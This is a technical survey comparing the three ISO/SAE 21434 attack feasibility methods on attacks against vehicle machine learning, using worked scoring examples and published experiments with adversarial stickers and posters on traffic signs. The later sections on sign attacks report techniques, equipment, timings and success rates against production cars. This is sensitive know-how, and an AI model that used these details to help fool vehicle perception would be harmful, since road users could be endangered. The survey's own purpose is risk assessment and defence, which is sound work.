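# ISO/SAE 21434 attack feasibility methods compared on attacks against vehicle machine learning

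## The standard's risk assessment and the three kinds of attack on machine learning

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is the international standard for protecting the electronics and software of road vehicles against attack. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it with SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It covers series-production vehicles from concept through manufacture and use to decommissioning, and it does not prescribe any particular technology. Its central procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers work out what an attacker could do to a vehicle, how much harm would follow and how easy the attack would be.

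Annex G of the standard gives three example methods for rating how easy an attack is. Each method uses different facts about the attack, so their ratings can differ. One comes from the evaluation of IT products and another from the scoring of software flaws, and both fit some attacks on machine learning poorly. For example, someone can alter a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it without touching the car, its network or its software. No published study appears to have rated the same attacks on vehicle machine learning models under all three methods.

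### A voluntary standard and a binding regulation

Under SAE's rules, use of the standard is "entirely voluntary". The legal requirement to assess risk comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It governs type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs before it can sell a new model in the countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer must hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type. If the assessment is missing or omits any threat on the regulation's list, the authority must refuse approval. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance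 page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency.

The regulation leaves the method of assessment open. A footnote lists ISO/SAE 21434 and two other standards as examples of what the authority's staff should know. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers that the regulation's requirements map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434. The UN's official interpretation document also refers to the standard, and session records on GlobalAutoRegs show that the chair of the responsible working party presented updates in June 2022 to match the published edition. ISO's catalogue page for *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) describes the standard as not legally mandatory but increasingly a de facto requirement.

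Most of the threats that UNECE lists are ordinary computer security threats, such as forged messages, malicious updates and stolen keys. Sensor interference and the extraction of proprietary software are among the entries closest to an attack on a learned model. However, a manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk", so a gap in the list does not justify leaving such attacks out of the assessment.

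The first edition, published in August 2021, is still in force in December 2026. BSI's catalogue listed the British version, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), as "Current, Under Review" in August 2026. Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the joint working group, expected in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that development of the second edition would start in 2026 and take three years or more. Krzeszewski also reported that the scope and structure would not change, and that the group planned to add guidance, including at least two worked examples of a TARA.

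### From an asset to a risk value

An attack on a speed limit sign shows how a TARA works. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign. The classifier, the model that sorts images of signs into types, identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Suppose a production car used such a classifier to set its speed.

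The analysts start with an asset, which is an object of value, and the property of it that needs protection, usually its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the asset is the speed limit that the classifier passes to the driving functions, and the property is integrity. Next they identify the damage scenario, which is the adverse consequence for a road user. In this case, the car drives at 80 through a street limited to 30 and hits a pedestrian. The threat scenario is the cause of that damage, here somebody making the classifier report a false limit. It does not yet include the attack technique, such as the use of the mirror. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, insist on this separation for attacks on chips and debug ports. It is just as useful for attacks on signs, because many techniques can lead to the same threat scenario.

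The assessment first considers the techniques in the attack path, which is the ordered steps from the attacker's starting position to the harm. In the mirror attack, the attacker gets within reach of the sign and uses a mirror to reflect light onto it as the car approaches. The classifier then misreads the sign, and the car speeds up. Putting a sticker on the sign would be a second path to the same harm, and tampering with the classifier's software inside the car would be a third.

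The analysts then have to make two ratings. They rate impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that they have to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. For the struck pedestrian, "severe" is a reasonable illustrative rating. The attack technique doesn't affect the impact rating. Breier and Hou stress that a sophisticated attack on a low-value asset remains a low-impact scenario.

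The other rating is attack feasibility, which is given to the attack path. It also has four levels: high, medium, low and very low. High means that the attack takes little effort.

Impact and feasibility together give the risk value, a whole number from 1 to 5. The standard includes an example matrix for this, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce in full:

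| Impact | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility | Very low feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the impact is severe or major, each step up in feasibility raises the risk by one. When it is moderate, low and medium feasibility give the same risk, and when it is negligible, feasibility does not affect the risk. Disagreements about feasibility therefore matter most where people can die. For the misread sign, changing the feasibility rating from very low to high raises the risk from 2 to 5.

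In the last step, the company uses that number to decide how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk, reduce it with countermeasures, share it (through insurance, for example) or retain it, and a risk rated 2 is much easier to retain than one rated 5. Approval authorities test vehicles by sampling, and under the UNECE regulation they focus the sampling on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates high. If the company rates an attack too low, it can therefore leave the attack without countermeasures, and the authority is also less likely to test for it.

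When several attack paths realise the same threat scenario, the scenario takes the rating of the easiest path, because an attacker who has a choice will not take a harder one. Unger and colleagues present this rule as part of the procedure, but Breier and Hou note more precisely that the standard gives it as an example.

This rule matters when comparing methods because a mistake in rating the easiest path affects the result directly, while a mistake about a harder path often has no effect because an easier path sets the scenario's rating. As a hypothetical example, suppose the analysts know of two paths to the false speed limit and rate the mirror medium and the software tampering very low. The scenario is then rated medium, and the risk is 4. Making the software even harder to reach doesn't change that. But if a different method also rates the mirror very low, the risk falls to 2, even though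 the car, the sign and the street are unchanged.

### Annex G and the freedom to choose

Annex G and the example risk matrix are informative, meaning they offer guidance and contain no requirements. According to Unger and colleagues, the standard recommends, but does not require, basing the feasibility rating on one of three approaches. The attack-potential method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack takes. The CVSS method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scheme for grading software flaws. The attack-vector method considers only the route of access, which ranges from a network connection to physical contact. A company may pick any of the three, so two suppliers to the same car may use different methods.

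The choice of method can change the feasibility rating. Breier and Hou applied all three methods to attacks that require physical access to a vehicle's hardware. Two methods rated feasibility very low every time, while the attack-potential method could give the same attack path any of the four ratings, depending on what the analyst assumed about the attacker.

Analysts can also rate feasibility by judgement. In the most relevant published example, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carried out a TARA for the neural networks an automated car uses to perceive its surroundings. In one threat scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rated its feasibility medium because the attacker needs to get physically close. In another, an attacker uploads manipulated images into the training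 data. They rated its feasibility high, citing "easy injection". Both scenarios came out as high risks. The judgements are plausible, but such short reasons give another team little to check. For instance, whether injection is easy depends on who can add images to the data set and who inspects them, and a method with explicit inputs would require the analyst to specify such details.

### Where vehicles use machine learning

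Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples well enough. No engineer writes down the resulting rules. Three uses of these models in vehicles matter for security.

The largest is perception. Gupta and Passerone describe vehicles that carry cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Learned models and rule-based software turn the raw signals into a list of objects, lanes and signs, which the planning and control functions act on. An error in the list can make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake for a person.

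Driver monitoring systems point a camera at the driver. A model estimates from the face and eyes whether the driver is attentive, distracted or falling asleep, and the car warns the driver or limits its assistance accordingly.

The third use is intrusion detection, in which software monitors the messages between the vehicle's control units and raises an alarm when the traffic looks abnormal. A machine-learning detector learns what is normal from recorded traffic. UNECE requires manufacturers to have measures that detect and prevent cyber-attacks on their vehicles, and such a detector is one way to meet part of that requirement. It is an unusual asset for a TARA because the model is itself a defence, and fooling it only helps an attacker hide another attack.

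### Evasion, extraction and poisoning

Gupta and Passerone count eight types of attack on vehicle vision and trace them to three surfaces: the input, the model and the data. Evasion belongs to the input, extraction to the model and poisoning to the data.

Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The mirror and the sign are an example. The attacker does not alter the model itself and may need no access to the vehicle's electronics.

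Extraction means obtaining a model's parameters or a working copy of the model. It breaches confidentiality but does not change how the car drives. Extraction is awkward to rate because ISO/SAE 21434 defines a damage scenario as a consequence that affects a road user, while a stolen model first harms the company that paid for its development. Breier and Hou point out that the standard allows a company to add an impact category for its own assets. Without such a category, the theft counts only as a step towards something worse, such as an evasion attack that the thief prepares on the copy, and the feasibility rating has to cover the whole attack path.

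Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker does this before the model reaches the car, typically in data sets and on servers outside the vehicle. Under ISO/SAE 21434, external systems such as back-end servers "can be considered" but are out of scope, and Krzeszewski reported that the second edition will not include them either. The UNECE regulation, however, requires the manufacturer to consider interactions with external systems and explicitly lists threats to back-end servers. A manufacturer that assessed only what is in the standard's scope could therefore miss an attack that the regulator expects it to have assessed.

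The difficulty of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's structure and parameters and can calculate which small change to an input will push the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and must work from the outputs or from guesses. In the strictest case, the attacker sees only the model's final answer, without any measure of its confidence. Gupta and Passerone cite work by Liu and Hu, who under this restriction still developed an object that misled seven different 3D models when placed in a scene.

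Some attacks transfer, meaning that they also work on models other than the one they were made for. An attacker can then develop the attack with full white-box access to their own model and use it on a car whose model they have never seen. Gupta and Passerone report one such case from Wang and colleagues, whose posters on the road surface made several camera-based detectors detect objects that were not there. Transfer is not guaranteed, and it makes a large difference to the feasibility rating. An attacker needs no confidential knowledge of the target if the attack transfers, but may otherwise have to extract the model first, and the difficulty of extraction then becomes part of the attack path.

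## The three rating methods and their arithmetic

The methods in Annex G differ in how much an analyst has to know before using them. The attack-potential method requires five judgements about the attacker's effort, the CVSS method requires four about the way into the system, and the attack-vector method requires only one. The resulting ratings still look interchangeable in a risk table.

### Attack potential

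The attack-potential method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an international methodology for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst picks one level for each of five factors and adds up the points, and a higher sum means a harder attack. Breier and Hou and Unger and colleagues both print these example values from the standard:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
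| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0–13 gives a high rating, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The largest possible sum is 57.

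Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains the levels of the other factors as they appear in EVITA, an older vehicle security project that uses the same five factors. A proficient attacker is familiar with the security behaviour of the system, while an expert also knows the algorithms, attack techniques and tools. Restricted information circulates between organisations, confidential information stays inside one, and only a few individuals hold strictly confidential information. An attacker can get specialised equipment without noticeable effort, but bespoke equipment has to be specially built.

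An attack scores 12 if it takes a proficient attacker (3) one month (4), using public information (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). Its feasibility is therefore high.

The best argument for this method is its detail. If two teams disagree about an attack, they can see which factor they rated differently and look for evidence on it. It can also distinguish easy physical attacks from hard ones, which the other two methods cannot. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, chose it for their worked example because it seemed the most complete of the three.

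However, more inputs leave more room for disagreement. Greiner and colleagues described a large supplier's first months with the standard in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*. According to Breier and Hou, they found that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently.

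EVITA rates the window of opportunity by how much access the attack needs. If a day or less is enough, on ten targets or fewer, the window is easy and scores 1. Breier and Hou rate it by how much access the attacker has. They rate the window as difficult, with 10 points, for a stranger who can reach somebody else's vehicle for minutes to hours. A ten-minute attack on a stranger's parked car could therefore score either 1 or 10, and that nine-point difference is wider than the medium or the low band.

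### The jump in elapsed time

The time scale has no level between one month and six months. An attack that takes five weeks therefore scores 17, 13 points more than one that takes four weeks. In the example above, the extra week raises the sum from 12 to 25 and moves the rating straight from high to very low. If the harm is severe, the risk value falls from 5 to 2.

This example is not a freak case. The other four factors allow 256 combinations of levels, and a count of all of them shows how far the time factor dominates:

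| Elapsed time | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 28 | 65 | 67 | 96 |
| Up to 6 months | 0 | 2 | 17 | 237 |

Increasing the development time from one month to six lowers the rating of every combination by at least one level, unless it is already very low. An attack that takes more than a month can reach even medium only if the attacker is a layman using public information and standard equipment, with an unlimited or easy window. Such a person is unlikely to spend months developing an attack on a neural network. In practice, the rating is nearly settled once the analyst decides that development took longer than a month.

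Papers also give different values for this level. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points for up to six months. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, give 4. Depending on which source the analyst uses, the sum for the example attacker at six months is 25 (very low), 18 (medium) or 12 (high).

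The value in the 2021 edition is 17. Breier and Hou explicitly attribute it to Annex G of that edition, and Unger and colleagues give the same number as the standard's own example. The 10 does not really conflict with this, because it comes from an account of EVITA and ISO/IEC 18045, not Annex G. The 4 is harder to explain, since Röttgermann and colleagues cite the 2021 edition. But their scale, which runs up to ten years, comes from a table labelled "I.7", and Costantino and colleagues count only eight annexes in the published standard, which makes the last one Annex H. The table most likely comes from an earlier draft.

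Costantino and colleagues score every factor from 1 to 4 and use their own bands, although they too say they follow Annex G. Readers can therefore compare ratings from different papers only after checking the scale behind each one.

### CVSS

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. A full CVSS score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage follows. Annex G takes only the exploitability part, because a TARA already rates the damage separately. Bergler (2023), whose data model for vehicle security makes the CVSS method the default, reproduces the annex's formula:

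E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

E is the exploitability value, and each of the other letters stands for one metric. CVSS version 3.1 assigns them these weights:

| Metric | Options and weights |
|---|---|
| V, attack vector | network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| C, attack complexity | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| P, privileges required | none 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| U, user interaction | none 0.85; required 0.62 |

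Complexity is high when success depends on conditions the attacker does not control. Privileges are the rights the attacker must already hold on the system, such as those of an ordinary user or an administrator. User interaction means that someone other than the attacker must act before the attack can work.

An E of 2.96–3.89 gives a high rating, 2.00–2.95 medium, 1.06–1.99 low, and 0.12–1.05 very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* lists 0.75 as the largest weight for the vector, but this must be a mistake, because it would limit E to 3.43, and the high band extends to 3.89.

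The main reason to use this method is that CVSS is common in vulnerability databases, which Röttgermann and colleagues see as its advantage. If a manufacturer learns of a flaw in a software library, the published entry will often already contain the four metrics, so the team can compute a feasibility rating within minutes. *ACTISM* (2024), a security modelling framework for vehicles, uses CVSS 3.1 rather than 4.0 because 3.1 is more common in the tools, processes and standards that the framework has to fit.

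The first of the formula's two built-in limits applies to physical access, where V is 0.20. The other three weights can be at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so their product is at most 0.556. Breier and Hou calculate that E therefore cannot exceed 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91. A low rating starts at 1.06, so every attack with a physical vector is rated very low, regardless of the attacker's skill, the cost of the tools or the quality of the defence.

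The second limit is that only one of the 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations of the four metrics gives a high rating. That combination is network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, with E = 3.89. E drops to 2.84 if the attacker has to be nearby, needs an ordinary account or depends on somebody else's action, and to 2.22 if the complexity is high, both of which are medium ratings.

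This count assumes an unchanged scope, which in CVSS means that the damage stays within the component that has the flaw. A changed scope raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50, which brings a second combination, network access with an ordinary account, up to high at 3.11. Annex G's range for P goes down to 0.27, which fits an unchanged scope, so the weights in the table apply.

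Of the 48 combinations, 27 are rated very low, 12 low, 8 medium and 1 high. These counts don't measure how common each kind of attack is. The only combination rated high describes a fairly classic internet attack, in which a stranger compromises an exposed service by sending it data.

### Attack vector

The attack-vector method uses only the first of those four metrics. It rates feasibility as high for a network vector, medium for adjacent, low for local and very low for physical. The idea is that an attack is more feasible when it can be carried out from farther away, because more people can try it and fewer of them get caught.

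The four vectors come from CVSS, which defines them for computers:

- Network: the attack travels over a network and can come from anywhere, including the internet. A car's mobile data connection is an example.
- Adjacent: the attack also uses a network, but only from close by or from within the same restricted network, as with Bluetooth or Wi-Fi.
- Local: the attack doesn't arrive through the network connection itself. The attacker works through the system's own functions for reading, writing or running files, for example with a login or by getting a user to open a file.
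- Physical: the attacker has to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component.

The method makes most sense early in a project, when the engineers may have a block diagram that shows a modem, a camera and a diagnostic socket, but no code, no chosen chip and no idea how long an attack would take. They could only guess at elapsed time, but the diagram already shows which interfaces an attacker could reach and from where. Breier and Hou note that the standard also uses attack vector in Annex E, where an example combines it with impact to set how rigorous the security work on a component has to be.

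Because the CVSS method contains the vector as well, the two methods are not independent opinions. Each vector allows 12 combinations of the remaining metrics, and the comparison comes out as follows:

| Vector | Rating by attack vector | Highest E | CVSS ratings of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 3.89 | 1 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 3 very low |
| Adjacent | Medium | 2.84 | 3 medium, 4 low, 5 very low |
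| Local | Low | 2.52 | 1 medium, 4 low, 7 very low |
| Physical | Very low | 0.91 | 12 very low |

The methods agree on 20 combinations, including the 12 physical ones, where agreement is unavoidable. CVSS gives the lower rating in 27 combinations and the higher rating in only one, a local attack with no other obstacle.

Attacks on perception models fit these definitions badly. An attacker who reflects light onto a speed limit sign uses no network, has no account on the car and never touches the camera. An analyst could call the vector physical, because the attacker must be present and handle an object. Adjacent is also arguable, because the false input reaches a receiver on the car from a limited distance, much as a Bluetooth signal does. An analyst who finds neither convincing could choose local. The attack-vector method rates the same attack very low if the vector is physical, low if it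 is local and medium if it is adjacent. If nothing else makes the attack harder, CVSS rates it very low for physical and medium for the other two.

### Earlier comparisons

Powley and colleagues at Coventry University compared the three methods while the standard was still a draft. According to Costantino and colleagues, Powley's team found the methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable, and warned that a company could make misinformed decisions about risk as a result. The finding has held up well, but the example scales may have changed between the draft and publication. Costantino and colleagues concluded from this finding that someone should find out which method comes closest to the feasibility of real attacks in each field of application.

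Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against the standard, assume that the methods will disagree. They expect CVSS to differ from attack potential because its inputs come from IT security, and the attack-vector method to differ even more because it is based only on distance. They offer no cases as evidence, since their paper is about fitting HEAVENS, another vehicle security method, to the attack-potential scale. *Assessment of Automotive Attack Feasibility Methods* (von Richthofen, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) compares the automotive methods with those of the railway and aviation industries.

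Two attacks on a power window illustrate the effect of this disagreement. Costantino and colleagues rated two ways of disabling the sensor that stops the window from closing on a hand, one through the vehicle's network connection and the other through the diagnostic socket inside the car. They assumed that both require a proficient attacker and restricted information. They also assumed that the network attack takes up to six months, with a moderate window of opportunity and specialised equipment, while the socket attack takes up to a week, with a difficult window of opportunity and standard equipment. On their own scale, they rated the feasibility of the network attack as low and that of the socket attack as medium.

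With the points from the 2021 edition, the network path scores 31, which makes its feasibility very low, and the socket scores 16 or 17 and stays medium. The attack-vector method reverses this order because it rates a remote connection high and a socket that someone has to reach by hand very low. CVSS also rates the socket very low. It rates the network path high or medium, depending on complexity, if the attacker needs no privileges and no help from a user.

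The two paths lead to the same severe harm, and the easier path sets the rating. The overall risk therefore differs by only one point, at 4 by attack potential and 5 by attack vector, but the choice of method changes what a team would secure first. A team using attack potential would start with the socket, while a team using the attack vector would start with the network connection and could leave the socket open because its risk value is only 2.

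Besides saying that the methods disagree, Breier and Hou argue that a feasibility rating is a claim about how well a component resists attack, and that none of the methods checks that claim by itself. Attack potential can at least account for resistance to physical attacks, but this can be outweighed by how much is already publicly known about the attack, which changes the sum by up to 16 points in their examples, and by who the attacker is, which changes it by up to 10. The high, medium and low bands are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide.

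This seems right for attacks on chips and debug ports, for which they worked it out. They explicitly exclude sensor spoofing, which they say needs its own feasibility interpretation. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. However, ISO/SAE 21434 still requires one rating per attack path.

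### Rules for rating the same attack three ways

A comparison between methods is fair only if they are applied to the same facts. The attack ratings in the following sections are original unless the text names a published source, and they follow one set of rules.

The rating applies to the complete attack path, but experiments on neural networks often cover only the middle of it. For example, researchers may compute a misleading image on a model they trained themselves. Unless the same image also works on the product, the path must include obtaining the carmaker's model.

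The literature offers three ways to combine the points for a path with several steps. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) takes the highest level that any step requires, so if one step needs an expert and another a proficient attacker, the path needs an expert. Unger and colleagues add up the points of all the steps. EVITA rates each step separately and gives the path the rating of the hardest step.

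The rule for combining an attack's steps can change its rating. Suppose an attack has two steps, each taking a week and requiring specialised equipment and only public information. The first needs an expert and has an unlimited window, for a sum of 11. The second needs a proficient attacker and has a moderate window, for a sum of 12. Both steps have high feasibility, so EVITA's rule rates the attack high. Adding up the highest level of each factor across the two steps gives 15, which is medium. Adding all the points gives 23, which is low.

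Adding everything counts the same expert and the same tools twice. EVITA's rule has the opposite fault, since it treats two demanding steps as no harder than one. Taking the highest level is better for expertise, knowledge, window and equipment, but not for time, because the time for each step adds up. The rule for the cases is therefore to add the durations and take the highest level of everything else. In the example, this gives two weeks, which falls under "up to 1 month", and a sum of 18, which is still medium.

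Each path gets two attack-potential ratings, one for a first attacker, who must develop the attack before using it, and one for a follower, who repeats a published or packaged attack. Smart card evaluation rules have long made a similar split, scoring the effort of finding an attack and showing that it works separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 has no such split, so an analyst can rate either attacker without saying which. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower in most cases, because vehicles can stay on the road for well over a decade and attack procedures spread in that time.

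The follower's advantage depends on what the first attacker leaves behind. A finished pattern that anyone can print saves almost all the development time, but a paper that describes a principle saves much less if the follower still has to collect data and tune the attack for another car. The follower's levels therefore have to reflect the remaining work, and they need evidence just as the first attacker's do.

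The CVSS and attack-vector methods have no input for time spent on development, so their ratings are usually the same for the first attacker and the follower. The ratings may differ if the follower's attack path is shorter. For example, if the first attacker had to open a control unit to copy a model but the follower can download that copy, the follower skips the physical step, and the attack vector may change.

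If the attack vector is debatable, as with the reflected light, the path gets a rating for each reading that the CVSS definitions can reasonably support. Choosing one reading by preference would hide a weakness in the method. If a path has steps with different vectors, its rating uses the vector of the step that requires the closest access.

The remaining CVSS metrics need a convention too. Ordinary driving does not count as user interaction, because the driver would pass the sign anyway. One could argue for the opposite choice, which would lower the highest possible E for a local vector from 2.52 to 1.83, and the rating from medium to low. Attack complexity is high if tests found that success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control, such as the weather or the car's exact speed.

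The window of opportunity describes the attacker's access to what they need to reach, such as a road sign, a sensor's view, a second-hand control unit or a server with training data. Someone who owns the car, or has bought a spare part of the same type, has an unlimited window.

Every level needs a source, such as a reported duration, a price, a list of equipment or a statement about what the researchers knew. If the source leaves two levels possible, the rating shows both results. This matters most for elapsed time, where the difference between four weeks and ten can outweigh all the other factors combined.

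The comparison needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the methods themselves, because judging a method by its own ratings would be circular. The measure used here is how long an attack took in practice, what it cost, what equipment it needed and how often it succeeded on real products. An attack counts as easy if outsiders made it work reliably on a product on sale to the public, with modest means and in a short time. It counts as hard if it took months, expensive equipment or inside information, or if it worked in the laboratory but mostly failed on real cars. Some attacks will fall in between or will not have been tested on a real product, and for these the evidence cannot settle which rating is right.

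This measure favors the attack-potential method because time and equipment are among its inputs. Money and success rate are more independent checks, because none of the three methods uses either as a direct input.

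## Printed stickers on traffic signs

A printed pattern on a real traffic sign can stop a car's recognition model from detecting the sign or make the model classify it as a different sign. A pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van can make the model detect a sign that does not exist. Hiding a sign and faking one take nearly the same skills and equipment, but the strongest results on cars that people can buy come from fake signs.

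### Laboratory results

The attacker starts with a model whose parameters they know, and a computer adjusts the colours of the pattern until the model gives the wrong output. A pattern tuned to a single photograph fails as soon as the camera moves. The computer therefore works with many simulated views of the sign (turned, resized, brightened or blurred) and searches for a pattern that succeeds in most of them. Researchers call the success rate over these views the pattern's robustness:

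R = (number of views t for which f(t(x + M·δ)) = y) / n

Here x is the image of the sign, δ is the pattern, and M is the mask that confines the pattern to the sticker's area. Each t is one of n simulated changes of view, f is the model, and y is the wrong output the attacker wants. R therefore depends on which views the researchers choose to simulate.

The best-known attack of this kind, RP2 (2018), produces stickers that can pass for graffiti. It still works on undefended models at short range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two RP2 paper bars covered about 19% of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, photographed from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign in only 6 of 16 cases, while versions hardened with the paper's own training method did so in 12. But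 a car at 50 km/h covers 4.58 m in a third of a second, so the test is weak evidence of what a car would read while it still had time to react.

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the effect of printed patches fades with distance. They put the patches on a stop sign in front of a small research car and recorded the detector's confidence that it saw a stop sign. At 30 cm, the largest patches lowered the confidence by 0.32 to 0.36 from a baseline of 0.78. At 90 cm, the same patches lowered it by at most 0.013. At 60 cm, a plain black square of the same size lowered the confidence more than any of the three optimised patterns did, which suggests that part of the measured effect comes from covering the sign.

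The choice of test model also makes the attacks look stronger than they are. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the classifiers that researchers usually attack, are significantly more susceptible than generic ones. The first experiments on the older REAP benchmark had already suggested that patches were a smaller threat than people had believed. REAP contains over 14,000 signs in real street photographs, and researchers can render a digital patch onto each sign with the right angle and lighting.

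### The Joint Research Centre's attempt to repeat an attack

In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to repeat a published sticker attack for their paper *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They chose GRAPHITE because they considered it the most advanced framework with adequate documentation and code. GRAPHITE typically starts with a pattern that covers the whole sign. Once the pattern reaches 80% robustness, GRAPHITE removes the areas that contribute least and optimises again, repeating this until the attack no longer works. The last successful version becomes the sticker.

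They tested the white-box version on the same German sign data and the same simple neural network as GRAPHITE's developers, using ten types of sign and two professional graphics cards. They had to write much of their own code, even though GRAPHITE's was available. The GRAPHITE paper did not specify some settings, and its code had faults they had to fix first.

The reproduction mostly succeeded on the computer. It reached an average robustness of 75%, close to the 78% they measured for the published implementation. Robustness fell to 55% with a different set of simulated views, so the attack may be overfitted to the views its developers chose. In a further test, a change of perspective alone reduced robustness from 70% to 23%. Adding a slight rotation of the sticker and changes in hue, brightness and saturation reduced it to between 7% and 18%.

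The researchers then printed stickers on ordinary office paper and placed them as accurately as they could on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made fairly little difference, but a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked. They concluded that, despite their expertise in AI and cybersecurity, they could not establish a stable process for making robust physical stickers in the limited time they had. They thought an attack under real road conditions would take significant resources and knowledge.

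A small team tested one attack, and the physical test was qualitative, with no success rate. A better-funded attacker might have got further. But the study is rare direct evidence of the work that remains for someone who has only a paper and its code. Hamon and Junklewitz treat that work as part of an attack's feasibility, under reproducibility and applicability.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The altered signs consistently fooled a production car's system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the system's internals.

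*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, reports much less success in a broader test of published attacks on four car models. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against stop sign recognition on the same car model. Three runs are too few to show that an attack is reliable, since one that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. Still, the overall results show that an existing sticker may work very well on one car and not at all on another.

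Wang described the work in more alarming terms in an announcement by UC Irvine (2025), saying that anyone could foil sign recognition in autonomous vehicles with only a color printer, free software and a computer with a graphics card. This is good evidence about the equipment needed, but it leaves out how seldom the stickers worked.

The researchers traced part of the failure to a design they call spatial memorization. Many commercial systems store a detected sign and keep it even if the model misses it in later images. A sticker meant to hide a sign therefore has to work throughout the car's approach, while a fake sign needs to fool the model only briefly.

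Suppose the system sees a sign in ten independent camera images and stores it in memory after a single detection. A sticker that hides the sign in 90% of images has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it in all ten. A fake sign that the model accepts in only 10% of images has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of entering the memory. Successive images are not independent, so real figures will differ, but faking a sign still has the advantage over hiding one.

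*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on fake signs. Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make patterns that resemble graffiti, logos or street art. The researchers printed the patterns as posters 60 cm wide and drove production cars from two leading brands past them on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that was not there.

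The researchers had no access to the models in the cars. They developed the patterns on YOLO v5, a freely available object detector, and generating an attack took 27 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. They also compared DiffSign with SIB, an older attack, on eight open detectors in simulation. SIB succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was made for but averaged 17% across all eight, compared with 83% for DiffSign. This poor transfer between open models may help explain why the older patterns failed on most commercial cars.

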